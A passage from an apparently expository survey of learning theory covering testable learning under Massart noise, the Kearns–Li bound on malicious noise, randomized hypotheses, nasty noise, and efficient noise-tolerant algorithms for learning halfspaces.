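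Ronitt Rubinfeld and Arsen Vasilyan proposed a weaker requirement in 2023, called testable learning. The algorithm either rejects the data or accepts and returns a hypothesis. It must satisfy two conditions, each with high probability:

- **Soundness:** if the algorithm accepts, its hypothesis has a label error of at most OPT + ε, whatever the data. OPT here means the lowest label error of any rule in the class.
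- **Completeness:** if the assumptions hold, the algorithm accepts.

The original framework tested only the distribution of inputs. *Testing Noise Assumptions of Learning Algorithms* (Goel, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) extended it to test the noise as well, and gave a polynomial-time algorithm for Gaussian inputs, hyperplanes through the origin and any fixed Massart cap below one half.

The algorithm cannot estimate each input's flip probability, because it never sees an input twice. Instead, it finds a candidate halfspace and checks that no other halfspace fits the labels noticeably better. An alternative halfspace matches more labels where it corrects the candidate's disagreements with them, and fewer where it creates new disagreements. Suppose the cap on the flip probability is 40% and the alternative is 18° away, so that the two halfspaces disagree on 10% of Gaussian inputs. If the labels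 that contradict the candidate are spread evenly, switching to the alternative gains at most 4 percentage points of accuracy on the labels and loses at least 6. The algorithm therefore has to check that the contradicting labels are not concentrated where switching to another halfspace could improve the fit.

Checking every rival separately would take time exponential in d, so Goel and colleagues divide the space into thin strips parallel to the candidate's hyperplane. Inside a strip, the region where a rival disagrees with the candidate is approximately a halfspace, and low-degree polynomials can give upper and lower bounds on the fraction of examples in that region. The algorithm then only has to compare the averages of these polynomials over the examples with their expected values under the Gaussian.

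Massart noise adds a difficulty because its errors need not be evenly spread. A Massart supervisor with cap η behaves like one who flips every label with probability η and then corrects some of the mistakes, so the wrong labels are a subset of an evenly spread set. On the mislabeled examples, the algorithm checks only that certain sums of squared polynomials, divided by a fixed sample size, stay below upper limits. Removing examples cannot increase these sums, so if the full set passes the test, the subset does too.

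*Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* extended testing to unbalanced halfspaces in 2026. Its algorithm checks that, in each strip and for every low-degree polynomial p, the average of y·h(x)·p(x)² is at least about β times the average of p(x)². This inequality holds under Massart noise when the candidate h is the target. The main technical advance is a set of polynomials whose approximation error is small relative to the region they approximate, however small that region is. Earlier approximations had a fixed absolute error and would have needed a degree of about 1/κ².

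Testing requires much more computation as the noise rate approaches one half. The 2026 paper proves that SQ algorithms for testable learning have complexity at least about d^(1/β²), ignoring constants and logarithms in the exponent, even for nearly balanced halfspaces. The exponent 1/β² is 100 for supervisor A and 2,500 for supervisor B. Learning from either supervisor without a test takes only polynomial time in 1/β, so for a supervisor close to chance, confirming that the result is near-optimal can take far more computation than finding it.

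When the noise cap is one half, the algorithm must accept labels that are coin tosses. Learning from such labels is trivial, since every hypothesis has a label error of 50%. But to accept safely, the algorithm has to rule out that some halfspace does noticeably better. Efficient algorithms can't distinguish the hard instances for adversarial label noise from coin tosses, so testable learning at this cap is as hard as learning under adversarial noise. Goel and colleagues proved this for SQ algorithms and gave a similar bound for all algorithms, assuming LWE is hard.

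The table gives the costs for Gaussian inputs, where matching lower bounds are for SQ algorithms and κ is at least ε.

| Noise and halfspace | Learning without a test | Testable learning |
|---|---|---|
| Massart, cap below 1/2, through the origin | poly(d, 1/ε, 1/β) | (d/ε)^poly(1/β) |
| Massart, fixed cap below 1/2, smaller side κ | d^Θ(log(1/κ))·poly(1/ε) | d^polylog(1/κ)·poly(1/ε) |
| Massart, cap of 1/2 | d^Θ(log(1/ε)), plus a factor 2^poly(1/ε) in running time | About d^(1/ε²) |
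| Adversarial label noise | About d^(1/ε²) | About d^(1/ε²) |

Goel and colleagues suggest that the student run the faster algorithm first and use the slower one for adversarial noise only if their test rejects. *Distribution-Robust Halfspace Testing* (2026) studies the related problem of checking whether a halfspace suits the data at all before running a learning algorithm. Existing efficient testers also depend on assumptions about the inputs. Testers that work for every distribution save almost no examples, because learning a halfspace takes only about d.

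### What a passed test certifies

Acceptance certifies that the hypothesis has nearly the lowest label error of any halfspace in the class. The algorithm of Goel and colleagues guarantees this on the sample even if the examples are not independent. The algorithm checks only the consequences of the Gaussian and Massart assumptions that its proof needs, so acceptance doesn't prove that the inputs are Gaussian or that the noise is Massart. Rejection doesn't mean that the hypothesis is bad, since data that are easy to learn from may fail the checks only because the inputs are not Gaussian.

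A test also cannot distinguish errors made at random on each label from errors the supervisor always makes on the same inputs. Suppose a supervisor picks 40% of inputs at random and always labels them wrongly. Since no input appears twice, the student's sample looks exactly like one with random classification noise at a rate of 40%.

Settled mistakes can be worse when they follow a pattern. Suppose supervisor C labels every input according to a halfspace 81° away from the target, so C is wrong on 45% of Gaussian inputs. These labels fit C's halfspace perfectly, so they satisfy the Massart condition with no noise, and completeness requires the algorithm to accept them. The student then receives a hypothesis close to C's halfspace. Its certificate of near-zero label error is valid, but the hypothesis disagrees with the target on about 45% of inputs.

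## The Kearns–Li limit on malicious errors

In the last section, knowing the input distribution helped the student because every input came from it. A malicious adversary supplies inputs as well as labels. Kearns and Li proved that if the adversary controls a share of ε/(1 + ε) or more of the examples, no student can guarantee a target error below ε, even with unlimited examples and computation. To guarantee an error below 10%, for example, the malicious noise rate must be below about 9.1%. Under random classification noise, a student with enough examples can reach the same accuracy at any rate below 50%.

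Turned round, the theorem means that a student facing malicious noise at rate ρ cannot guarantee a target error below ρ/(1 − ρ).

### Two targets that produce the same examples

Kearns and Li call their technique the method of induced distributions. The input distribution and the adversary together determine, or induce, the distribution of examples that the student sees. Kearns and Li choose both so that two different targets lead to the same distribution of examples.

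A version with two inputs, a and b, shows the idea. Both candidate targets label a as −1, but one labels b as +1 and the other as −1. A genuine input is b with probability ρ/(1 − ρ) and a otherwise. Whenever the adversary controls an example, it supplies b with the wrong label.

1. The student receives a genuine b, correctly labelled, with probability (1 − ρ) × ρ/(1 − ρ) = ρ.
2. It receives a b from the adversary, wrongly labelled, also with probability ρ.
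3. Under either target, b therefore carries each label half the time, and every other example is an a labelled −1.

The examples contain no information about which target is the true one, so more of them would not help. Whatever label the student chooses for b is wrong under one of the two targets, and the target error is then the whole weight of b, ρ/(1 − ρ). Choosing the label by a single coin toss fails half the time, while PAC learning requires success with probability 1 − δ. An adversary with a higher rate can make its extra examples genuine, so higher rates are no easier for the student.

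The table shows what the student sees in 1,000 examples.

| Rate ρ | a, labelled −1 | b, labelled +1 | b, labelled −1 | Least error a fixed prediction can guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 800 | 100 | 100 | 11.1% |
| 0.2 | 600 | 200 | 200 | 25% |
| 1/3 | 333 | 333 | 333 | 50% |
| 0.45 | 100 | 450 | 450 | 81.8% |

At ρ = 1/3, the bound for a fixed prediction reaches one half, the error of guessing. Supervisor D from the first section, at 45%, is well above 1/3.

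This adversary uses hardly any of the powers the model allows. It ignores the student's internal state, does no computation and repeats a single false example. Knowing the input distribution would not help the student, because it is the same under both targets. The argument applies to any class containing two rules that agree on one input and disagree on another, such as the class of halfspaces.

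Kearns and Li used an older form of the model in which the learner draws positive and negative examples separately and must have low error on both. Their construction needs four inputs instead of two, but the adversary's method is the same.

They also applied it to students who see only positive examples. Suppose there are t candidate targets and t special inputs, and each target rejects a different one of the inputs. The genuine positive examples then include the other t − 1 special inputs, each with probability ε/(t − 1), and the adversary supplies the missing one as often as each of the others appears. The student cannot tell which of the t inputs to reject. The tolerable rate is therefore below ε/(t − 1), provided the student must succeed with high enough probability. For conjunctions over 101 variables and an error of 10%, this bound is 0.1%, about a ninetieth of the limit for students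 who see both kinds of example.

### Why ERM attains the limit

With enough examples, ERM can guarantee a target error arbitrarily close to ρ/(1 − ρ). In a sample of n examples, about ρn come from the adversary, and the target can disagree only with those labels. ERM returns a rule h that disagrees with no more labels than the target does. If h has target error e, it disagrees with about e(1 − ρ)n of the genuine labels. So e(1 − ρ)n is at most about ρn, and e is at most about ρ/(1 − ρ).

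Kearns and Li's analysis covers only rates below ε/4. They showed that at these rates any rule that fits a share 1 − ε/2 of the noisy sample is good enough. For a class of N rules, the student needs a number of examples proportional to ln(N/δ)/ε, the same order as with correct labels. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, a 2025 survey, still states that the highest tolerable rate is of order ε, and that any method that finds approximately consistent rules in a finite class can tolerate a rate of that order.

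### How many examples the student needs near the limit

The number of examples needed grows quickly as the malicious error rate ρ approaches the limit. Let Δ = ε/(1 + ε) − ρ be the remaining distance. In the two-input example, now with weight ε on b, correct labels on b arrive at a rate of (1 − ρ)ε and false ones at a rate of ρ, a difference of (1 + ε)Δ, or roughly Δ. Over n examples, the correct labels lead by about Δn on average, while the chance variation in this lead is about √(2εn). The student can therefore rely on the majority label only when n is well above 2ε/Δ².

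*Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* gave the first substantial lower bound of this kind. For any class of VC dimension V, the student needs on the order of ε/Δ² + V/Δ examples. The paper also describes an algorithm that matches this bound, up to logarithmic factors, for the class of all subsets of V points. Close to the limit, ERM needs more, at least about Vε/Δ² examples, so for some distributions a better algorithm exists.

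Suppose V = 100 and ε = 10%, again ignoring constants and logarithms. With correct labels, the student needs about 1,000 examples. When the noise rate is one percentage point below the limit, the lower bound is 11,000 examples and ERM needs 100,000. At a tenth of a point below, the lower bound is 200,000 and ERM needs 10 million. ERM therefore reaches the best possible accuracy for a fixed prediction, but it can use far more data than necessary.

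### Predictions that toss a coin

All of this assumes that the hypothesis always gives the same answer on the same input. The theorem does not hold for randomized hypotheses, although Kearns and Li remarked that their results did. A hypothesis that predicts +1 on b with probability one half is wrong there half the time under either target, so its error is ½·ρ/(1 − ρ). Such a hypothesis tosses a new coin for each prediction, unlike a learner that tosses one coin and then commits to a label.

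No randomised hypothesis can do better in the example, because any other probability increases the error under one of the targets. *Randomized hypotheses and minimum disagreement hypotheses* showed that the highest noise rate at which an error of ε is possible becomes 2ε/(1 + 2ε). For an error of 10%, this limit rises from 9.1% to 16.7%.

With two inputs, the student can see where to toss the coin, but in a large class most inputs appear once or never, and the student must decide how uncertain to be about each. In *Sample-efficient strategies for learning in the presence of noise*, Cesa-Bianchi, Dichterman and colleagues (1999) showed that an error close to ½·ρ/(1 − ρ) is possible with a sample larger than the number of possible inputs, because the student can then rely largely on memory. With a sample proportional to V, the lowest error they achieved was 6/7 of ρ/(1 − ρ), and their method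 seemed to require solving a hard combinatorial problem. They also proved that near the new limit, the student needs about Vε/Δ² examples, where Δ is now the distance between ρ and 2ε/(1 + 2ε).

They asked whether a learner could achieve the full factor of one half with a reasonable sample size. Blanc answered yes in April 2026, with an algorithm that comes within s of ½·ρ/(1 − ρ) for any class, using about V/s² examples and about 1/s calls to an ERM procedure. For a factor of 0.51 instead of 0.5, about V/s examples are enough, up to logarithmic factors.

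### A budget for mistakes

Blanc's hypothesis assigns every input x a number r(x) between −1 and 1 and predicts +1 with probability (1 + r(x))/2. A value of 0 is a fair coin toss. For each candidate target c in the class, the loss is the average over the sample of

2c(x)y − c(x)r(x) − r(x)y.

If the label y agrees with c(x), this expression is four times the chance that the hypothesis predicts the wrong label. If y contradicts c(x), the terms containing r cancel and the value is −2. A loss of zero or less therefore means that the hypothesis's expected number of mistakes on examples that agree with c is at most half the number of examples that contradict c.

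Suppose c is the true target. Only the adversary's examples, about ρn of them, can contradict it. The hypothesis then makes at most about ρn/2 mistakes on the (1 − ρ)n genuine examples, so its error is at most about ½·ρ/(1 − ρ). ERM satisfies a similar condition without the factor of one half, because its mistakes on the examples that agree with c cannot outnumber its total disagreements with the labels, which cannot outnumber c's.

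The student does not know which candidate is the true target, so it looks for one r whose loss is zero or less for every c in the class. Such an r works at any noise rate, and the student does not have to know ρ.

### From a lottery over targets to a single hypothesis

To show that such an r exists, Blanc treats the problem as a game in which the student chooses r and an opponent chooses c. The loss is linear in r, so von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem applies. It implies that if the student can always find a good reply when the probability distribution over candidates is known, then some mixture of replies is good against every candidate.

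Replying to a known lottery is easy. Let m be the average of c(x) under the lottery at some input x. If 60% of the probability is on candidates that label x as +1, then m = 0.2. The average loss on an example with this input is 2my − r(m + y). It is at most zero for both possible labels if

2m/(1 + m) ≤ r ≤ 2m/(1 − m).

For m = 0.2, r must lie between 0.33 and 0.5, so the student should predict +1 with a probability between 67% and 75%. Copying the lottery would give 60%, which is too low, and following the majority every time would give 100%, which is too high.

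The hypothesis also has to work on inputs outside the sample, so r must come from a class of limited complexity. Blanc builds r from majority votes. Each prediction uses seven rules drawn from the lottery. With probability 16/19 the prediction is their majority vote, and otherwise it is the output of the first rule alone. At m = 0.2, the prediction is +1 about 69% of the time, which is inside the permitted range.

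Seven is the smallest number of rules that works. Near an even split, the permitted range narrows until r must be exactly twice m. For small m, a majority of five rules gives about 1.88 times m, which is too little, and a majority of seven gives about 2.19 times m. Mixing in the single rule lowers this to twice m. The VC dimension of seven-way majorities is at most a constant multiple of V, so the sample size stays proportional to V.

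The student finds a suitable lottery step by step.

1. It starts with a lottery that contains a single rule from the class.
2. It computes r from the current lottery and looks for the candidate c with the largest loss.
3. If that loss is small enough, it stops. Otherwise, it adds c to the lottery and repeats step 2.

The search in step 2 is an ERM problem with weighted examples. An example has weight 2 − r(x)y, which ranges from 1 if the hypothesis predicts the given label with certainty to 3 if it predicts the opposite label with certainty. As in boosting, the student gives more weight to examples it currently gets wrong, but no example weighs more than three times as much as another. Blanc showed that the process is a case of the Frank–Wolfe method from convex optimisation, a connection that ChatGPT-5 had suggested, and used this to prove that the process ends after about 1/s rounds.

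The majorities are essential, because mixtures of single rules from the class can fail. Suppose there are ten inputs, and each rule in the class labels exactly one of them +1. The genuine inputs are spread evenly over the nine that the target labels −1, and the adversary, at a rate of 10%, always supplies the tenth, also labelled −1. The student then sees all ten inputs equally often, always labelled −1, whichever rule is the target. Any mixture of single rules therefore has an expected error of at least 10% for at least one target, compared with an optimum of 5.6%. The majority of any three different rules labels every input −1, so it makes no mistakes on genuine inputs.

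### Why only heavy points stand in the way

The lower bound of ρ/(1 − ρ) for fixed predictions depends on putting all of the disputed weight on one input. Suppose instead that b is a region of many rare inputs, and that the adversary spreads its false examples evenly over it. A student with a fixed prediction for each input can then label half of the region +1 and the other half −1. It is wrong on half of the region's weight under either target, as if it had tossed a coin for every prediction.

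In general, the student can take a randomised hypothesis, toss the coin once for each input and keep the result. Blanc showed that if no input has probability above p, then with probability at least 1 − δ this adds at most about √(p·ln(1/δ)) to the error, because many small deviations largely cancel. With p at one in a million and δ = 1%, that is about 0.2 percentage points, ignoring constants. The student can generate the tosses from a short random seed instead of storing a result for every input.

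For continuous inputs, then, even fixed predictions can come close to ½·ρ/(1 − ρ). But when one input has a large weight, rounding its coin toss to a fixed prediction makes the student either right or wrong on the whole weight.

### Nasty noise and adversarial label noise

Under both nasty noise and adversarial label noise, the best error for a fixed prediction is 2ρ. The student cannot do better when two targets disagree on a single input of weight 2ρ, because the adversary can change half of the labels there, and the student again sees an even split under either target. ERM achieves 2ρ because its rule and the target each disagree with at most a share ρ of the labels, so they disagree with each other on at most 2ρ.

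A coin toss would halve the error in this example, to ρ. For adversarial label noise, Blanc proved that an error of ρ is achievable for every class, with about V/s⁴ examples and 1/s² calls to ERM. The algorithm finds an r that agrees with each candidate target at least as well as the labels do. If c is the true target, the labels disagree with c on a fraction ρ of inputs, so r's error against c is at most about ρ. This makes r about as accurate as the labels, but not necessarily more accurate. Blanc also showed that the agreement requirement on r is equivalent to multiaccuracy, a condition from algorithmic fairness research that rules out systematic bias on any group in a given family.

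For nasty noise under an unknown input distribution, the optimal error is 3ρ/2, and the algorithm for malicious noise achieves it without modification. Its mistakes on the examples that the adversary left alone make up at most about ρ/2 of the clean sample. It may also be wrong on every example that the adversary replaced, which is a further share ρ.

Blanc's matching lower bound uses the nasty adversary's power to remove examples. Suppose the noise rate is 10% and the class can label 1,000 inputs in every possible way. One input, u, makes up about 10% of genuine examples, and a second, secret input, w, makes up another 10%. The rest share the remaining 80% equally. The adversary replaces nearly all examples of w with wrongly labelled copies of u. It leaves just enough copies of w, all wrongly labelled, to make w as common as the ordinary inputs, at about 0.08% of the sample. The student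 can only guess the label of u, which gives an expected error of 5%. It predicts the label it sees for w, as it should for the ordinary inputs, and this adds another 10%, for a total of 15%.

A student who knows the input distribution would notice that an input expected to make up 10% of the sample has almost disappeared. It could toss a coin there as well and reduce its total error to 10%. Blanc proved that this works for every class. For each candidate target, the student estimates what share of the examples the adversary must have changed if that candidate were the true one, by counting the labels that contradict it and checking for regions that contain more of the sample than they should. The student then looks for a hypothesis whose disagreement with each candidate is no larger than the share estimated for that candidate. The resulting error is at most ρ + s.

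The student can use about V/s⁴ unlabelled inputs, uncorrupted by the adversary, in place of a full description of the distribution. No efficient version is known, even when the student can call an ERM procedure.

| Noise and type of prediction | Optimal error | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 1/3 | ρ = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, fixed | ρ/(1 − ρ) | 11.1% | 25% | 50% | 81.8% |
| Malicious, randomised | ½·ρ/(1 − ρ) | 5.6% | 12.5% | 25% | 40.9% |
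| Nasty or adversarial label noise, fixed | 2ρ | 20% | 40% | 66.7% | 90% |
| Nasty, randomised, unknown inputs | 3ρ/2, at most 50% | 15% | 30% | 50% | 50% |
| Nasty with known inputs, or adversarial label noise, randomised | ρ | 10% | 20% | 33.3% | 45% |

The figures are worst-case target errors and leave out the allowance s. Figures above 50% arise only when a few inputs have a very large weight.

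ERM is optimal among fixed predictions in all three models, but no single randomised method is optimal in all of them. Suppose that 70% of the sample is a, labelled −1, 20% is b labelled +1 and 10% is b labelled −1. If a malicious adversary with rate 10% added the negative copies of b, the student must predict +1 on b at least 75% of the time to be optimal. If the supervisor instead mislabelled 20% of all inputs, making b look positive, the student may predict +1 on b at most 67% of the time. The sample is the same in both cases, so the optimal way to randomise depends on which kind of adversary produced it. Blanc's algorithm for malicious noise is a reasonable compromise, because its guarantee of 3ρ/2 also holds for adversarial label noise.

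### How much harder nasty noise is for efficient students

Without limits on computation, nasty noise at most doubles the optimal error under malicious noise for fixed predictions and at most triples it for randomised ones. Blanc and colleagues compared the two models when the student must also be computationally efficient. They found the models essentially equivalent if the student has to work under every input distribution, but the gap can be arbitrarily large if it only has to work under a single known distribution.

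The equivalence holds because removing examples amounts to changing the input distribution. Suppose the nasty adversary removes a share ρ of the clean data and adds the same amount of false data. A learner that can handle malicious noise under every distribution can treat the remaining clean data as coming from a different distribution, on which it has some error e. Its error on the original distribution is then at most e(1 − ρ) + ρ, because it has error e on a share 1 − ρ of inputs and may be wrong on all the rest. If e is the optimal error under malicious noise, this bound equals 2ρ for fixed predictions and 3ρ/2 for randomised ones. Both are optimal under nasty noise, so the conversion cannot be improved in general.

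The nasty adversary also sees the whole sample before it acts, while the malicious one sees only the examples so far. Guy Blanc and Gregory Valiant had already proved that this difference matters little, but using their result made the number of examples grow too quickly as δ fell. The usual solution is to run the algorithm on several batches and test the results on fresh examples. Under nasty noise, one adversary corrupts all the batches and the test set together, so they are not independent, and Blanc and colleagues showed that this procedure can fail. Their replacement increases the number of examples only by a factor of order log(1/δ) times a polynomial in the inverse of the extra error allowed.

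When the input distribution is known, the student may depend on it, so the argument about changing distributions no longer applies. To construct a large gap, Blanc and colleagues use labels that spell out a codeword on one part of the inputs, with each bit repeated many times. On the rest, the labels look random to anyone who does not know a key that depends on the codeword.

A malicious adversary can add false copies of a bit, but it cannot remove the genuine ones. When it adds false copies, the learner sees both values and treats the bit as missing. The learner can then use the code to reconstruct a short list of possible codewords from the other bits, and test each candidate on the remaining inputs. A nasty adversary, by contrast, can overwrite every copy of a bit. Because the codewords are mostly 0s, it can turn all the 1s into 0s with a small budget, leaving the learner with the same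 string of zeros whatever the secret was.

A student that ignores contradictory pairs loses this advantage. The malicious adversary can delete a genuine example by adding a copy with the opposite label, since the student will disregard both. It uses one example for the deletion and a second for a false replacement, whereas a nasty adversary makes the same change with one. So if such a student withstands malicious noise at some rate, it is guaranteed to withstand nasty noise only up to just under half that rate. Blanc and colleagues proved that the factor of two is necessary if one-way functions exist.

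### How close efficient students can get to the limit

Blanc's algorithm is fast only if the student has a fast procedure for ERM, and for many classes nobody knows one. Kearns and Li give an example where ERM is easy, the class of symmetric functions, whose value depends only on how many of n bits are 1. The student sorts the examples into n + 1 groups by the number of 1s and takes a majority vote in each. This tolerates a malicious noise rate of ε/8, within a constant factor of the limit, and requires the same order of examples as learning from correct labels.

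Kearns and Li also showed how to convert any efficient algorithm for correct labels into one that tolerates a malicious noise rate of order ln(m)/m, where m is the number of examples the original algorithm needs. The student draws batches of m examples and searches for a clean one, as in the section on SQ algorithms. By the equivalence above, a similar result holds for nasty noise.

The tolerable rate is much lower than for symmetric functions. If V = 100 and ε = 10%, m is about 1,000 and the rate is of order 0.7%, compared with the Kearns–Li limit of 9.1%. The rate falls roughly in proportion to 1/V, while the limit does not depend on V.

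For conjunctions, Kearns and Li gave evidence that part of this gap is unavoidable. They related the problem to set cover, which asks for the sets of least total weight, chosen from a given list, that together cover a collection of items. Each condition in a conjunction "covers" the negative examples that violate it, so finding a conjunction that fits nearly all the examples is a kind of covering problem. An efficient algorithm that approached the limit and always output a conjunction would approximate set cover better than the best method known at the time. Conjunctions are a simple kind of halfspace, but the argument does not apply to algorithms that may output other hypotheses, including more general halfspaces.

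## Efficient algorithms for halfspaces under malicious noise

The Kearns–Li limit allows a malicious noise rate of almost ε for a target error of ε. ERM comes close to this limit, but running it on halfspaces is NP-hard in the worst case. The first efficient algorithms tolerated rates about d times lower. Later ones tolerate a constant times ε when the inputs are well behaved, and a rate that does not shrink with ε when the inputs also form a few well-separated clusters.

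### Searching for a clean batch

Kearns and Li take any efficient algorithm that learns from correct labels and run it on many batches of m examples, in the hope that one batch is clean. This lets it tolerate a malicious noise rate of order ln(m)/m. If the algorithm reaches an error of ε/8 at least half the time on clean batches, 2m²·ln(3/δ) runs are enough for at least one to succeed with probability 1 − δ/3.

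The student then tests every hypothesis on fresh examples. Some of these examples are false too, but if the rate of false examples is at most ε/8, the student can still tell accurate hypotheses from inaccurate ones. A hypothesis with error ε/8 disagrees with at most about ε/4 of the test examples, while one with error ε disagrees with at least 3ε/4 of them.

For halfspaces, the batch size m is about d/ε, so the method tolerates a noise rate of order ε/d, times a logarithmic factor. It quickly becomes impractical at higher rates. With d = 1,000 and ε = 10%, m is about 10,000. About one batch in 22,000 is clean at a noise rate of 0.1%. At 1%, which is still far below the Kearns–Li limit, only about one in 10⁴³ is clean.

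*Learning Halfspaces with Malicious Noise* (Klivans, Long and Servedio, 2009) describes another algorithm, due to Kannan, that tolerates a noise rate ρ of order ε/d. If no halfspace fits the whole sample, Helly's theorem on convex sets implies that the sample contains a group of d + 1 examples that no halfspace fits. At least one of them is false, since the target fits all the genuine ones. The algorithm discards the group and repeats until some halfspace fits the remaining sample. It discards at most d genuine examples for each false one, so this halfspace has an error of order ρd.

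### The link to set cover

Kearns and Li's reduction from set cover was an early sign that efficient algorithms might tolerate less malicious noise than the information-theoretic limit allows. It turns a set-cover problem into the problem of learning a conjunction, with one variable for each available set.

1. For every item to be covered, the reduction creates a negative example in which a variable is 0 exactly when its set contains the item. A conjunction that rejects all these examples therefore corresponds to a choice of sets that covers every item.
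2. Most positive examples have every variable equal to 1. The rest have a single 0, and each variable takes its turn with a probability proportional to the cost of its set. A conjunction disagrees with positive examples at a rate proportional to the total cost of its sets.
3. Let the target be the conjunction for the cheapest cover. The positive examples that contradict it play the part of malicious noise.

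A learning algorithm that tolerates a noise rate of ε/r and outputs a conjunction would find a set cover within a factor of 2r of the minimum. The greedy algorithm achieves a factor of about the logarithm of the number of items, and Irit Dinur and David Steurer proved in 2014 that reducing this factor by any constant multiple is NP-hard. An efficient learning algorithm that outputs conjunctions over n variables therefore cannot tolerate a noise rate much higher than ε/log n, unless NP-hard problems have efficient randomised algorithms.

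Kearns and Li used a greedy covering algorithm to learn conjunctions of at most k conditions with malicious noise at a rate of about ε/k, ignoring logarithmic factors. This rate does not depend on the number of irrelevant variables.

### Limiting the weight of each example

No efficient algorithm is known to learn halfspaces at a malicious noise rate much above ε/d without assumptions about the inputs. Learning with adversarial label noise is believed to be intractable in that setting. In *Smooth Boosting and Learning with Malicious Noise*, Servedio (2003) assumed a margin γ and inputs of length at most 1, and tolerated a noise rate of order εγ.

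Servedio's weak learner takes the weighted average of y·x and uses it as the weight vector of a halfspace. Each genuine example contributes at least γ in the direction of w*, and a false one can subtract at most 1. If false examples have at most γ/4 of the total weight, the average has a component of at least γ/2 along w*, which gives an advantage of γ/4.

Servedio kept false examples below that share by using a smooth booster, which never gives an example more than 4/ε times its original weight. The method therefore tolerates a sample in which a share εγ/16 of the examples are false, or about 0.06% when ε = γ = 10%. Servedio also proved that the 4/ε cap is within a constant factor of the lowest possible, because a booster with a cap 64 times lower would let a student exceed the Kearns–Li limit.

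### Finding examples that pull together

If inputs are spread evenly over a sphere, the average of y·x points towards w*. But its length is only about 0.8/√d, because in high dimensions most of each input is perpendicular to any given direction. False examples that all point the same way add a vector of length ρ to the average. For d = 10,000 and ρ = 1%, the false examples contribute a length of 0.010 and the genuine ones 0.008, which is enough to turn the average by 52° and cause a target error of 29%. Averaging alone therefore tolerates a noise rate of only about ε/√d.

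To have this large an effect, the false examples must line up along one direction, which makes them detectable. Genuine inputs have an average squared component of 1/d = 0.0001 in every direction. The false examples add 0.01 in the direction they share, a hundred times as much. The 2009 algorithm of Klivans and colleagues uses this difference to remove outliers from a sample of n examples.

1. Find the direction v in which the average of ⟨v, x⟩² is largest. This is a standard eigenvector calculation.
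2. If that average is below 10·ln(n)/d, stop.
3. Otherwise, remove every example whose own ⟨v, x⟩² is at least 10·ln(n)/d, and return to step 1.

With high probability, each round removes at least 4n·ln(n)/d false examples and at most 6d·ln(n) genuine ones. When n is much larger than d², the learner loses few genuine examples.

Some false examples survive, but the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits their combined contribution to the average in any direction to order √(ρ·ln(n)/d). The genuine examples contribute 0.8/√d, so the false ones turn the average by an angle of at most order √(ρ·ln n). The algorithm therefore tolerates a noise rate of order ε²/log(d/ε). This rate depends on the dimension only through a logarithm, but it shrinks with the square of ε, and in low dimensions the generic method can still tolerate more noise.

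For other log-concave inputs, the average of y·x may be inaccurate even without noise. It still gives a weak hypothesis, so Klivans and colleagues combined outlier removal with smooth boosting. The reweighting introduces another factor of ε, and the tolerable noise rate falls to order ε³/log²(d/ε).

### Reweighting instead of removing

Awasthi, Balcan and Long (2013), in *The Power of Localization for Efficiently Learning Linear Separators with Noise*, used a softer form of outlier removal. The student looks for a weight q(x) between 0 and 1 for each example, subject to two conditions:

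- the average weight is at least 1 − ξ, where ξ is an upper bound on the share of false examples;
- in every direction v, the average of q(x)·⟨v, x⟩² is at most a fixed bound.

Giving weight 1 to genuine examples and 0 to false ones would meet both conditions. The student cannot tell which examples are genuine, but any weights that meet both conditions are good enough. Both conditions are linear in the weights, and an eigenvector calculation finds the direction that most violates the second. Standard convex optimisation therefore finds suitable weights in polynomial time.

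Suppose the inputs are Gaussian in 100 dimensions, with variance 1 in every direction. The adversary places 3% of the examples at a distance of 10 along one direction. These examples are no longer than a typical Gaussian input, which also has length 10, but they raise the average square in that direction to 0.97 + 3 = 3.97. If the student must bring this average down to 2 by removing at most 3% of the total weight, the removed weight has to come from examples whose squares in that direction average at least 66. Genuine examples practically never lie that far out in a fixed direction, so the student has to reduce the weight of the false ones, to about 0.34 each. Their total pull falls from 0.30 to 0.10.

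An adversary who knows the bound would do better to place its examples at a distance of 5.85. The average square is then just within the bound, so no weight has to change, and the pull is 0.18, close to the maximum possible under the bound.

### Narrowing the search to a band

A bound on squares still allows malicious examples an influence of order √ρ, so a single round of reweighting would again require ρ to be about ε². Awasthi and colleagues avoided this requirement by working in phases, each of which only has to reduce the error by a constant factor.

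In each phase, the student uses only examples in a band around its current hyperplane, and it narrows the band as the error falls. Outside the band, all hyperplanes near the current one give almost the same predictions. Inside it, a fairly crude hypothesis is enough to make progress, so the student can tolerate a constant fraction of false examples there.

The adversary may put all its false examples in the band. If ρ is 0.1% and the band contains 4% of the genuine inputs, about 2.4% of the examples in it are false. When the band has shrunk to 1% of the genuine inputs, about 9% are false. The narrowest band contains a fraction of order ε of the inputs, so false examples remain a small minority in every band if ρ is below Cε for some small constant C.

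Within the band, the student reweights the examples and minimises the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y⟨w, x⟩/τ), which penalises examples that are misclassified or within distance τ of the hyperplane, where τ shrinks along with the band. About log(1/ε) phases are enough, and the method works for any log-concave distribution with mean zero and variance one in every direction. The rate Cε is within a constant factor of the best possible, even for inputs spread evenly over a sphere, but the theorem does not give a value for C.

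The original analysis required about d³ examples. Shen (2021), in *Sample-Optimal PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Malicious Noise*, proved that essentially the same algorithm needs only about d/ε, ignoring logarithms, the same number required with correct labels. Reweighting can succeed only if the genuine examples in the band meet the bound in every direction. Shen expressed this as a condition on the largest eigenvalue of a random matrix, which stabilizes after far fewer examples than could be shown with the earlier proof's general-purpose tools. The algorithm also handles nasty noise at a rate of order ε, if the student may request a new corrupted sample for each phase.

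### A rate that does not shrink with ε

Shen (2025), in *Efficient PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate*, a result first released in 2024, combined a margin with an assumption about the distribution:

- every genuine input is at least γ from the target's hyperplane, with γ ≥ 16·ln(2/ε)/√d;
- the inputs come from at most 64 equally common log-concave clusters, each with variance at most 1/d in every direction and a centre within 2γ of the origin.

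The algorithm then tolerates any malicious noise rate up to 2⁻³², about one in 4.3 billion. This rate is tiny, but it does not shrink with ε. For ε = 10⁻¹² in a million dimensions, the required margin is 0.45, and the tolerated rate is about 230 times the general Kearns–Li limit.

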